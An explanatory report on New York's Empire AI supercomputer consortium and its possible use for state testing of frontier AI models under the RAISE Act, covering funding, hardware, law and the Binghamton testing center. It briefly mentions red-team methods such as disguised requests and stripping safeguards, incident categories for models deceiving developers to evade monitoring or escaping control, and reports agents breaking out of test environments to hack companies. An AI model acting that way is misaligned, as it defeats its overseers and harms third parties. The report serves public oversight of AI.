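# Empire AI and State-Funded Supercomputers as a Means of Testing AI Systems

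## What Empire AI is and why a state might test AI systems on it

Empire AI is a consortium of ten research institutions in New York State that share supercomputers at the University at Buffalo, a campus of the State University of New York (SUNY). The state, the members and private donors pay for it. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed the project in January 2024, and the first machine began running that October. Professors and their research groups use the machines. Those at Buffalo have studied early-childhood education, drug discovery, wildfire prediction and quantum materials with them, according to the University at Buffalo's *Officials break ground on Empire AI's permanent home at UB* (2026).

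In November 2026, the state launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University to test advanced AI models on Empire AI's machines. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes transparency and incident reporting requirements on the companies that develop the most capable models. Under a law of that kind, officials learn about a model mainly from its developer. The question is whether a supercomputer built for academic research can help a state check what AI companies say about their models.

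### Models, computing and evaluations

An AI model is a very large mathematical function that computes a reply to a user's text. The reply depends on the model's weights, which are numbers (many billions in a large model) that the developer arrives at through training. During training, a program has the model predict the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with the actual text, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this across a vast collection of data. Later rounds, on smaller and more selective data, train the model to follow instructions and decline some requests. Anyone who then has the weights can run the model or alter it. Engineers call running a trained model to get outputs "inference".

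Training and inference both consist largely of huge numbers of multiplications, many of which can be done at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs) suit this work because they can process thousands of tasks at once, according to *Empire AI Impact Analysis* (2025), a study by the consultancy HR&Advisors for a group named Friends of Empire AI. A GPU supercomputer is a cluster of many servers full of GPUs, connected by fast links so that they can share one job.

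Empire AI, in Buffalo, has 480 GPUs in all, too few to train a competitor to the leading commercial models. According to HR&A Advisors, even GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since overtaken, took months to train on thousands of GPUs. Most tests, however, consist of asking a finished model questions, which it can answer on a small fraction of the hardware used to train it.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Suppose a company reports that its model refuses nearly all requests for help with making a biological weapon. To check this, testers write several hundred such requests, some of them plain and others disguised as fiction or as a series of innocent-looking chemistry questions. They send each request to the model many times, because the same model can answer the same question differently. Human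 experts or a second model then grade the replies by a rule set in advance, and the testers compare the refusal rate with the company's. A gap might come from a mistake, from easier questions in the company's test, or from a disguise the company never tried.

How much a public supercomputer adds to such a test depends on where the model runs. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model for free, so testers could run one on Empire AI as often as they like, and even retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. Outsiders can use a closed model only by sending requests to servers run by the developer or a partner, usually through an API (an interface that lets one program use another), and those servers do the inference. Empire AI could still run the grading model, generate the disguised requests and store the results, but the heaviest computing would happen elsewhere.

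HR&A Advisors divide the benefit of a supercomputer into capability, or what kinds of analysis researchers can do, and capacity, or how much of it they can do. Testers need both, because a very large open-weight model will not load unless enough GPUs can pool their memory, and a thorough evaluation may take many thousands of runs.

### The consortium and the law behind it

In January 2024, Hochul included Empire AI in her proposals for that year's legislative session. Tech:NYC, an association of New York technology companies, made the case for it to legislators in its *Memo of Support* (2024). Its mostly economic argument was that universities would get computing none could easily afford alone, the state would attract researchers, and smaller companies could build AI products in partnership with the consortium.

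The legislature included the plan in Part TT of a budget bill that became law on April 20, 2024 (LegiScan, *NY A08808*). Its core is now section 361 of the Economic Development Law (New York State Senate, *New York state empire artificial intelligence research program*, 2024). The section establishes a "state-owned research and computing facility" at Buffalo for responsible research and development, with the aim of furthering uses of AI in New York that are ethical and serve the public. The section does not mention testing, auditing or regulation.

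The state owns the facility, but a separate not-for-profit corporation operates it. The founders had incorporated it and adopted bylaws by October 2024, according to SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches First Phase of Empire AI* (2024). Gudsy's directory entry, *Empire Ai Consortium*, lists the corporation as a tax-exempt 501(c)(3) organization, with a ruling dated May 2025. Its board has members from the state and the universities. Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg LP and one of the project's donors, chairs the board. Robert Harrison, a computational scientist at SUNY's Stony Brook University, became interim executive director at the launch and still held the post in December 2025, according to HR&A Advisors.

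Empire AI's founding members were SUNY, the City University of New York (CUNY), Columbia University, Cornell University, New York University, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and the Flatiron Institute, the Simons Foundation's in-house research arm. The Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, the University of Rochester and the Rochester Institute of Technology joined in 2025. SUNY takes part through its Albany, Binghamton, Buffalo and Stony Brook campuses. Binghamton, which hosts the state's new testing center, therefore already belongs to the consortium. A state agency with no such tie would have to ask a private corporation or one of its members for time on a machine in a state-owned building.

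The legislature required the consortium to file a plan of operation with the state's division of science, technology and innovation within a year of incorporation, and to send copies to the governor and legislative leaders. The plan had to cover the consortium's mission, its principles for the ethical use of AI, the admission and rights of members, privacy, and cybersecurity. The consortium must also submit certified financial statements each May. Both requirements come from a part of the act that expires after five years, in April 2029. In 2025 the State Senate proposed stronger transparency rules for Empire AI and removing the expiry date for financial oversight, but the Assembly left the proposal out of its own budget (Business Council of New York State, 2025).

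Empire State Development, the state's economic development agency, must also publish an annual report on the facility from May 1, 2027, with no end date. The required contents listed in the New York State Senate's *Empire AI consortium reports* (2024) include state and private investment, the money disbursed so far, jobs, research areas, compliance with the state's contract and the number of small businesses that got access to the equipment. These items measure an economic development project. A legislature that had safety testing in mind would presumably have required the number of models tested and the test results.

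The act also limits how the land can be used. SUNY may lease part of the Buffalo campus to the consortium for up to twenty years, for an "artificial intelligence data science technology hub and computing center". If the site stops serving that purpose, the lease ends at once, and the land and everything on it go back to SUNY. The description is loose enough that evaluating AI models would hardly breach it. In *Ground Lease* (King, 2025), SUNY's chancellor asked the university's trustees in December 2025 for authority to sign the lease.

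### The money

Official funding figures for Empire AI have grown from $400 million to $500 million. They combine capital money (for buildings and equipment) with operating money, and include both money promised and money already paid.

In early 2024 Hochul asked for $250 million in state capital. In a memo, Tech:NYC wrote that the money would pay for property, plans, design, construction, renovation, administration and incidental costs. The memo also listed expected funding of $125 million from private universities and donors, $25 million each from SUNY and CUNY, and $2.5 million for the operating costs of SUNY's participation. Together with the state's share, these amounts add up to $427.5 million, but the stated total was roughly $400 million. Some of the difference may be double counting, since $25 million from SUNY over ten years equals $2.5 million a year.

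The enacted budget included the $250 million. SUNY committed $25 million over ten years, as two of the project's sponsors announced in the New York State Senate's *State Legislators Announce Major Investment In Artificial Intelligence At University At Buffalo* (2024). Together they make up the "up to $275 million" in state funding cited in Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *EmpireAI Supercomputer* and elsewhere. With more than $125 million from the founding institutions and private partners, the total passed $400 million.

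The consortium's membership and budget both grew in 2025. Hochul proposed another $90 million in capital, alongside $50 million from the new members and $25 million in SUNY operating money over ten years, according to the Rochester Beacon's *UR, RIT join artificial intelligence consortium*. Lawmakers approved the $90 million that spring, raising the state's capital commitment to as much as $340 million and total funding to more than $500 million, according to Nealon (2025) in *Empire AI, housed at UB, awarded $40 million, Gov. Hochul says*. The announced sums come to about $565 million if the 2025 SUNY money was new, or $540 million if it was the 2024 pledge again, and both totals are consistent with the official figure of "more than $500 million."

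Actual spending is harder to establish. In June 2025 the board of Empire State Development approved $40 million for the second machine's equipment, the Central New York Business Journal reported. HR&A Advisors put construction and equipment for all three phases at $196 million between 2024 and 2027, of which $90 million would go to suppliers and contractors in the state. That figure was partly a forecast and predates the latest delay to the third phase. The same study gives larger figures, including a potential $266 million a year in added research productivity, but these depend on assumptions about how widely industry adopts the results, and Friends of Empire AI commissioned the study. The first official count of money disbursed is due in the May 2027 report.

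Private donors paid to start Empire AI. The Simons Foundation, which supports research in mathematics and the basic sciences, donated the first machine and lent expert staff so work could begin before the state had built anything. Secunda's family foundation is the other named donor. Researchers who publish results from the machines thank the state and both foundations in a standard acknowledgement, which Columbia University's *Empire AI* provides for users.

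For a testing program, the split between capital and operating money may matter more than the total. The state's own contribution is almost entirely capital, which pays for chips and construction. Evaluations also need people every year to design the tests, run them and defend the results, and the only operating money in these announcements is SUNY's $25 million (or $50 million) over a decade.

### The machines

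Empire AI names its systems Alpha, Beta and Gamma. Alpha began with 104 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs in 13 servers, according to UAlbany's *Empire AI Alpha*. At launch, it was 243rd on the Top500, which ranks the world's supercomputers by their speed on a standard linear algebra problem. An upgrade in fall 2025 brought it to 192 GPUs in 24 servers, 18 with H100s and six with the newer H200s.

Beta has 288 Nvidia B200 GPUs in four racks, and 60 nodes of general-purpose processors for preparing data and ordinary scientific computing. The links between GPUs within a rack are fast enough for work on models with trillions of weights, and the University of Rochester mentioned training such models when it invited its researchers to apply for time. According to the University at Buffalo's *Empire AI Beta, housed at UB, now fully online* (2026), Beta has 11 times Alpha's training capacity, 40 times its inference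 capacity and eight times its storage.

Beta has only about 2.8 times as many GPUs as Alpha had at launch, so the rest of those gains, roughly fourfold for training and fourteenfold for inference, must come from better chips and better connections between them. Gains of that kind vary a good deal with the job, so the multiples need some care. The University of Rochester had earlier told its researchers to expect up to about seven times Alpha's speed in training and 20 times in inference. In both sets of figures, inference improves much more than training, which suits evaluation better than it suits most of the work the machine was bought for.

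Beta also arrived late. Rochester's invitation gave a start date of December 2025, HR&A Advisors expected the system in early 2026, and Columbia University told its users to expect it at the end of May. Hochul announced that the system was fully online in the first week of August 2026. More than 300 projects were already in the queue.

Gamma will be Empire AI's permanent home, in a 46,000-square-foot building on the University at Buffalo's North Campus. HR&A Advisors expected it to be at least five times as powerful as Alpha and Beta. As recently as August 2026, the university gave the end of 2027 as the completion date, but at the groundbreaking on November 19, 2026, the date given for a working facility was late summer 2028. Columbia University lists completion in early 2028, which is consistent with the late-summer date if the building is finished some months before its computers are ready.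 Any state testing on Empire AI will therefore have to fit on Alpha and Beta for at least the first year and a half of the RAISE Act.

On July 14, 2026, Hochul signed Executive Order 62, which paused discretionary state permits for new hyperscale data centers (the very large ones that serve cloud and AI companies) while the state works out new environmental and electricity-grid standards. The pause does not apply to Empire AI, as Columbia University tells its users, because the order exempts facilities used primarily for research.

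### Why the state built it, and why it might test there

In an announcement that SUNY carried when Alpha launched, Hochul's office explained why the project was needed. The office said that computing for AI had become very expensive and that large technology companies held more and more of it, with "outsized control of the AI development ecosystem". It said that academic researchers, public interest groups and small companies were falling behind, and that Empire AI would close part of the gap.

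The *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025), which covers high-performance computing at more than 50 American research institutions, found university systems "comparatively under-resourced" next to those of the national laboratories and the largest cloud companies. Empire AI's mission, according to its *Who We Are*, is "to give New York's academic researchers the advanced computing resources they need" for ambitious research in the public interest.

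In 2024, the governor's office and Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, both argued that letting more people do research would benefit AI safety. The governor's office warned that the exclusion of researchers had "enormous implications for AI safety and society at large". Morrisett said that the academics who would use the machine were also studying the limitations of AI and the policies needed to make it trustworthy. Neither proposed that the state should examine a company's product and check whether the company had described it truthfully.

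HR&A Advisors counted 139 projects on Alpha by November 2025 and sorted them by the industry they might help: 52 in technology and digital media, 47 in biotechnology and life sciences, and 40 in advanced manufacturing and clean technology. Columbia had the most projects, with 34, followed by Cornell with 27 and SUNY with 22. Safety testing was not a category. Some of the 52 technology projects may well deal with the safety of AI models, but the categories are too broad to tell.

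None of this makes the machine unsuitable for testing AI systems, and there are decent reasons to try. Testers who want to run a large open-weight model, or remove its safeguards to see how it behaves without them, need hardware under their own control. A state could rent it, but several of the big cloud providers also develop frontier models or invest in companies that do, which is awkward for a test meant to be independent. Empire AI's hardware already exists, and the public has paid for much of it. Its members also employ people who know how to run large models, some of whom study how such models fail.

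However, every hour that goes to an evaluation is an hour that one of those 300 projects does not get. How much an evaluation would gain depends on what the testers lack. Empire AI can supply GPUs, but a larger computer in Buffalo will not give testers permission to examine a closed model in depth, the staff to design a good test, or the legal power to ask a company for more than it chooses to publish.

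## Establishing what New York law allows the state to test

The RAISE Act gives New York no power to test frontier models. It requires developers to publish and report certain information and penalizes false statements, but it doesn't let an agency demand access to a model, order a test or require an outside audit. To test frontier models on Empire AI, the state will have to rely on the freedom any researcher has to study an available model, the developer's consent, or the attorney general's powers under other laws.

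### From the first bill to the final Act

The legislature passed the Act in 2025, and Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. In a memorandum, she objected that the bill as drafted would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature made the changes through a chapter amendment, a second bill that revises one the governor has just signed. Hochul signed the amendment (A9449 in the Assembly, S8828 in the Senate) on March 27, 2026. It repealed and replaced the original article. Much of the new text comes from California's AI safety law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

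The negotiations reduced the fines to a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In earlier versions, the fines were $10 million and $30 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

An audit duty may have disappeared as well. Kilpatrick Townsend's *From Transparency to Oversight*, an alert about the law as first signed, lists "audit" among the obligations on large developers. The amendment repealed the entire old article, and the new one contains no such duty. The final text, which the New York State Senate published as S8828, mentions outside evaluators in two places. Large developers must describe how they handle "using third parties to assess" catastrophic risks, and must report how far outside evaluators took part in assessing each new model. A developer could apparently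 meet the reporting requirement by stating that it used none.

### Who must disclose what

The Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion), counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The Act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State", a condition that a popular chatbot easily meets. Testers cannot work out the number of training operations from a model's answers, so they need information from the developer even to establish whether the Act covers it.

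Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover a model that gives bad medical advice or screens job applicants unfairly.

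Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they identify dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, protect unreleased weights and manage their internal use of models. They must follow the framework and review it at least once a year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. A summary can leave out the questions, the number of runs and the settings, which would make the assessments harder to repeat. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security details, but they must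 keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator with a subpoena could still ask for it later.

Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include theft of model weights and loss of control of a model, if either leads to death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months.

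Two of the Act's definitions have exceptions for evaluations. Giving an outsider a model mainly for evaluation does not count as "deploying" it, so a developer can let testers examine an unreleased model without first publishing a transparency report. The definition of a deception incident also excludes anything that happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". If testers in Binghamton provoked a model into deceptive behavior, that alone would not oblige the developer to file a report.

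### What DIGIT and the attorney general can do

The Act assigns its administration to an office within the Department of Financial Services. Hochul has named it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Its first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who used to run compliance at an AI security company, as Spangler reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026).

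Large developers must register with DIGIT by January 1, 2027, through a portal that opened on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The registration, which the Act calls a disclosure statement, gives the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. The section in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. Registration involves no inspection of the model, however, and the section does not allow DIGIT to turn a company away on safety grounds.

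Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority as broad. This seems right for rulemaking. DIGIT may write rules to implement the Act and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. It could plausibly use that clause to require more detail about a company's own tests, such as the exact model version and number of attempts, which would make an independent retest much easier. A rule forcing a company to hand over the model itself would be harder to defend, since access to a model is neither a report nor a publication.

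DIGIT's enforcement powers are narrower. It can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to register or to correct false information, and it can recover unpaid assessments. The Department of Financial Services examines the banks and insurers it supervises, but the legislature gave the department's new office no comparable power to examine AI developers.

Large developers fund DIGIT through annual assessments, each paying a share of its costs. The Act does not provide for technical partners, though state agencies can ordinarily hire contractors under general procurement law. It is less clear whether DIGIT could charge developers for testing. The assessments cover the direct and indirect costs "of administering the obligations imposed by this article". Checking a published safety result arguably fits those words, because the Act forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A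 general research program on AI safety probably does not, so the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research (the Center) would need other money for most of its work, regardless of any agreement with DIGIT.

The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish or submit a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement or violates its own safety framework. The maximum penalty for a first violation is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Smaller frontier developers also have reporting duties, but the penalty clause does not apply to them. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act.

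On November 17, 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, which will lead enforcement of the Act. The unit will also give technical help to investigators elsewhere in the office, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). It was still hiring at the time.

### Which duties a test can check

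Empire AI's computer in Buffalo can help check claims about how a model behaves, but much of the Act concerns company conduct, as the table shows.

| Duty | What running the model could show | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a published safety framework | Whether safeguards described in it work on the released model | Whether staff followed the procedures |
| Publish a transparency report | Whether testers get similar results | How the company ran its own tests |
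| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Whether a statement about the model's behavior is wrong | Whether the company made it reasonably and in good faith |
| Report critical safety incidents | Whether the model can repeat the behavior | Whether the incident happened, and when staff knew |
| Summarize risks from internal use | Nothing, unless testers get the internal model | Almost everything |
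| Register and pay assessments | Nothing | Ownership, revenue and payment |

Suppose a transparency report states that a model failed to break into a simulated company network. Testers can build a similar network, give the model the same tools and let it try several hundred times. If it gets in, the result casts doubt on the report. If every attempt fails, the testers have learned less, because a more skillful team might have got the model to succeed. They would also need to know that they had tested the version described in the report, since developers often update models after release.

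Company records are the only way to check whether a developer met the 72-hour deadline. If someone stole a model's weights and used them to injure people, investigators would need access logs and internal messages to establish when the developer's staff found out, because they could not learn that by running the model.

Experiments can measure how much a model helps a novice plan a dangerous procedure, but no test can settle a company's claim that its safeguards make a mass-casualty attack sufficiently unlikely. That claim also depends on how many people will attempt an attack in the next two years, what other help they will have and what level of risk the public should accept, none of which an experiment can measure.

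A test that clearly contradicted a published claim would still not prove a violation. The ban covers statements that are *materially* false or misleading, and it exempts good-faith statements that were "reasonable under the circumstances". A developer could answer that its engineers had used an accepted method and that the state's testers had found a newer one. The attorney general would then have to show what the company knew when it published, which would again require getting its records.

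### Testing as research and testing as investigation

Professors do not need a statute to let them download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and publish what happens, or query a closed model within the provider's terms of use. Researchers at a state university can do this work as freely as those at a private one, subject to the model's license and the rules for using the supercomputer. It fits the research purpose in Empire AI's founding law and SUNY's description of the Center as an academic center for "foundational technical research" into the safety, security and transparency of AI.

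An investigation usually seeks something a company would prefer to keep private, such as an unreleased model, the full results of an internal test, or employees' messages about them. The state then needs legal authority to compel the company to provide it, and the company can fight the demand in court. The RAISE Act lets the attorney general sue over violations but adds no new means of gathering evidence. Developers have no duty to respond to research, so they can ignore a critical paper whether it comes from Binghamton or anywhere else.

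Research findings can still lead to an investigation. DIGIT must set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents. It must review developers' reports and may review the public's. A researcher who found that a published claim was false would have no incident to report but could take the evidence to the attorney general. DIGIT may also include any information it considers relevant to frontier model safety in its annual report, first due in January 2028. Test results from the Center could appear there without any change in the law.

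The Act mentions Empire AI once, in a list of exemptions. It exempts the consortium entirely, and accredited New York colleges and universities to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. The exemption gives neither group any role in enforcement. The Act counts fine-tuning toward the training threshold, so without the exemption, a laboratory that retrained a frontier open-weight model to study its safeguards might have to explain why it was not itself a frontier developer.

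### Testing ordinary products under other laws

The attorney general has more laws to enforce when the product is an ordinary chatbot or hiring tool. The RAISE Act does "not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026). New York's general consumer protection law forbids deceptive business practices and lets the attorney general issue subpoenas before filing a case. Other statutes address particular harms. One requires chatbots to make reasonable efforts to identify and respond to suicidal thoughts, and further protections for children who use chatbots begin in June 2027, according to StateScoop's *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026).

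Testing the suicide requirement would be fairly simple. Clinicians could write several hundred conversations in which a fictional user hints at or openly mentions self-harm, and testers could run them through the public version of the product. If the chatbot missed many of the clear cases, the attorney general could subpoena the company's tests and complaint records to find out whether the company had known about the problem. For a hiring tool, testers could submit pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or age and compare the scores. A consistent gap would be useful evidence under the state's discrimination law. Both tests would use only a small part of a supercomputer's capacity.

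States have already used such powers: Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) reported that a coalition of them subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026. But subpoenas ordinarily compel documents and testimony. It is much less clear whether one could make a company deliver a working copy of its weights for the state to run, and a developer that had invested billions of dollars in those weights would surely contest it.

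### Bills that would add a power to examine

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill at the end of October 2026 that would fill much of this gap. Their RAISE Act 2.0 (S10731) would require independent examiners, licensed by the state, to evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments. It would cover companies that build frontier models and have spent more than $1 billion developing them over three years, including those that have not yet released a product. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), the bill would also let DIGIT limit the computing power developers use for training and automated AI research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities.

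Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that to judge companies' claims, examiners need as much technical knowledge as the companies' own researchers. That is an argument for public expertise, and perhaps for a public machine on which examiners can practice and check methods. But the bill is only a proposal, and it would not require licensed examiners to work for a university or use Empire AI.

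In November 2026, Hochul promised further AI proposals, but she had published no text by early December. In September, she had said the state might investigate safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", a means of shutting a system down. A rule requiring such safeguards would create another claim to test, and a demonstration would probably have to take place on the developer's own computers.

### The federal threat to state AI laws

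Federal law could preempt, or displace, the RAISE Act before the act produces much to check. President Donald Trump's December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Spangler reported that the order created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws inconsistent with that policy. The order also directed the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws it considers onerous, and told agencies to look into similar conditions on discretionary grants.

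StateScoop overstates the order's legal effect by describing it as banning states from enforcing their AI laws. A president can direct federal lawyers to sue and can attach conditions to money where Congress allows it, but only the Constitution, an act of Congress or a rule that an agency had the power to make can displace a valid state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has contested each federal preemption move since the order, makes a similar argument in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The main court fight by late October 2026 was over Colorado's AI law, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*.

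Congress could override state AI laws, which the order cannot do. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The ban would likely cover most of the RAISE Act's duties, since they fall on developers and concern frontier models. StateScoop reported in mid-November that the proposal was still a discussion draft.

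A separate bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act, would introduce federal audits and transparency reports for frontier developers, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. If Congress passed such a bill along with preemption, New York's testers would lose the state disclosures but might gain federal ones to check. The RAISE Act already lets DIGIT accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's, provided that developers send the state copies of their reports.

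Preemption of the RAISE Act would almost certainly not stop voluntary testing at a state university. A professor who runs an open-weight model, or tests a closed one with the developer's permission, is not enforcing a state law, and the draft's reported wording does not cover research. In a related labor case, the Supreme Court ruled in 1993 that a Massachusetts agency could set labor terms for its own construction project because it was acting as a property owner and not as a regulator. Preemption could be a problem if New York made a company's right to operate in the state depend on a test at Binghamton, because that would look like regulation.

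The damage to the Center's work would be less direct. Without the RAISE Act, developers could stop publishing the summaries the state requires, which testers might check. The attorney general could no longer use the act's penalties for false safety claims, and DIGIT would lose the fees that pay for its oversight. Consumer protection law could still cover deceptive advertising if Congress left general laws in place. The Center could still test any models it could obtain, but developers would have less reason to care about the results.

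## Choosing who runs the tests

New York has given the job of testing frontier models to a university center whose researchers mostly work elsewhere. The choice fits the law, which lets professors study models but gives no agency the power to demand a model. The Center should also produce good new testing methods. But checking each new model soon after its release takes a permanent staff, and the RAISE Act does not require the Center to do these checks.

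### Four possible testers

The state could have hired testers at DIGIT, the office that administers the RAISE Act. Managers there could order a test by a given date, and legislators could question those managers if it went badly. The staff could also read the confidential risk summaries that developers must send the state, and developers' fees might cover part of the cost. But hiring would be slow. Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire nine months after she signed the Act, and that hire is a compliance lawyer. People who can run difficult evaluations can earn far more at the companies they would be checking, and civil service pay scales limit how much the state can offer them.

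A private evaluator would be the fastest choice. METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that specialize in evaluations, have tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, so they already have the software, the staff and working relationships with developers. A contract could set deadlines and require publication. The state would pay only for the tests it ordered, but each test would probably cost more than if state employees ran it, and the expertise would leave with the contractor. An evaluator that depends on developers' goodwill for early access also has a reason to avoid offending them.

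Federal testers would cost New York nothing. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, and it can work with government weapons experts who hold security clearances. But New York would have no say in which models they tested, when they tested them or how much they published. The two governments also disagree about whether states should regulate AI at all. In September, Hochul called President Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions", while a White House official told Spangler that a patchwork of state laws would undermine American innovation. It would be odd for the state to make its AI law depend on tests by an administration that wants to displace that law.

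A university center gives the state a wide range of expertise at a low price, because the universities already pay most of their professors' salaries. Empire AI's members can also apply for time on its machines. Professors can publish results that embarrass a company or the governor, and other scientists will check their methods. The same freedom makes professors hard to direct, since DIGIT cannot order one to drop a project and test a model that came out last week. Public scrutiny would also be uneven, because New York's Freedom of Information Law covers Binghamton, a state campus, but generally not private universities such as Columbia.

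### The January plan

Hochul announced the Center on January 21, 2026, ten months before anyone described it as a state testing program. According to SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center* (2026), a group of donors led by Tom Secunda, the Binghamton graduate who chairs Empire AI's board, gave $30 million, the largest academic donation in Binghamton's history. SUNY was to add $25 million in capital.

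According to the announcement, the Center aimed to become the country's only public academic center for foundational research on AI safety. The claim to be the only one is doubtful, since the University of California, Berkeley, also a public university, has had an AI safety research center since 2016. Hochul said the Center would give New Yorkers confidence in how organizations develop and use AI, "particularly in public sector applications". That suggests she was at least as interested in the software that state agencies and hospitals use as in the products of the largest AI companies. Secunda came closer to the later plan, describing research that could test systems, measure their performance and explain their behavior.

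Binghamton University's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Center for AI Responsibility and Research* divides the center's work into four areas. Safety and security research covers whether AI systems behave as intended and how to prevent misuse. Transparency research is meant to explain how the systems reach their results. The university also wants to develop shared datasets and standards that make scientific work with AI repeatable, and to study safeguards that keep systems within ethical guidelines.

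The same page gives five examples of AI research by Binghamton's faculty. Zhaohan Xi works on making large AI models more secure and reliable, which is close to what a frontier evaluation requires. The others study the detection of AI-generated content, online hate speech, clickbait and misinformation, and robots that assist visually impaired people. A university with this mix of projects would need outside help to test the most capable models. In January, ten Binghamton projects had approval to use Empire AI's first machine, according to *Binghamton receives largest academic gift in University history to establish AI center* (2026).

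SUNY and Binghamton promised to immediately begin a national search for the Center's leaders and affiliated faculty. The university chose a building at 4736 Vestal Parkway to house the Center temporarily.

### The November launch

On November 10, 2026, Hochul launched the Center with a new emphasis. *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026) reported that it would conduct "independent" testing of frontier AI systems, do scientific research and train AI safety experts. "They'll independently test and analyze the world's most powerful AI systems," Hochul said (News 12, *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems*, 2026).

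The research program remained, but testing now came first, and the systems to be tested were those of the leading developers. Events during the year may explain part of the change. By September, several developers' AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser) had broken out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. The RAISE Act was also about to take effect, and the governor, who says that companies' word is not good enough, needed someone to check their claims.

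More than 80 researchers will take part. They will work from their home institutions and use Empire AI's machines remotely, according to Newsroom America's *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director of New York's AI Safety Research* (2026), a summary of Columbia's own announcement. Hell Gate's *Can New York Rein in AI and Profit From It, Too?* (2026) reported that the Center would "employ" about 80 scientists, but that is probably the wrong word. The figure of 80 counts contributors and gives little indication of how many hours a week each will spend on the Center's work.

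Jeannette Wing, Columbia's executive vice president for research, and Greg Morrisett, dean and vice provost of Cornell Tech, are the Center's interim co-directors, so the search that SUNY promised in January had not produced a permanent head by the launch. Both also have demanding jobs at their own universities. They are computer scientists best known for work on programming languages and on mathematical methods for showing that software does what its designers intended.

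That background fits the research areas in which the state plans to recruit nationally. FingerLakes1.com's *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026) lists the mathematical foundations and limits of AI, the formal verification of systems, and the behavior of complex autonomous systems. It also lists hardware security and privacy, understanding models and aligning them with intended goals, and the use of AI in science and biosecurity. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precise specification. Researchers can do this for some ordinary software, such as the program that confines an AI agent to its test environment, but nobody knows how to do it for the general behavior of a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

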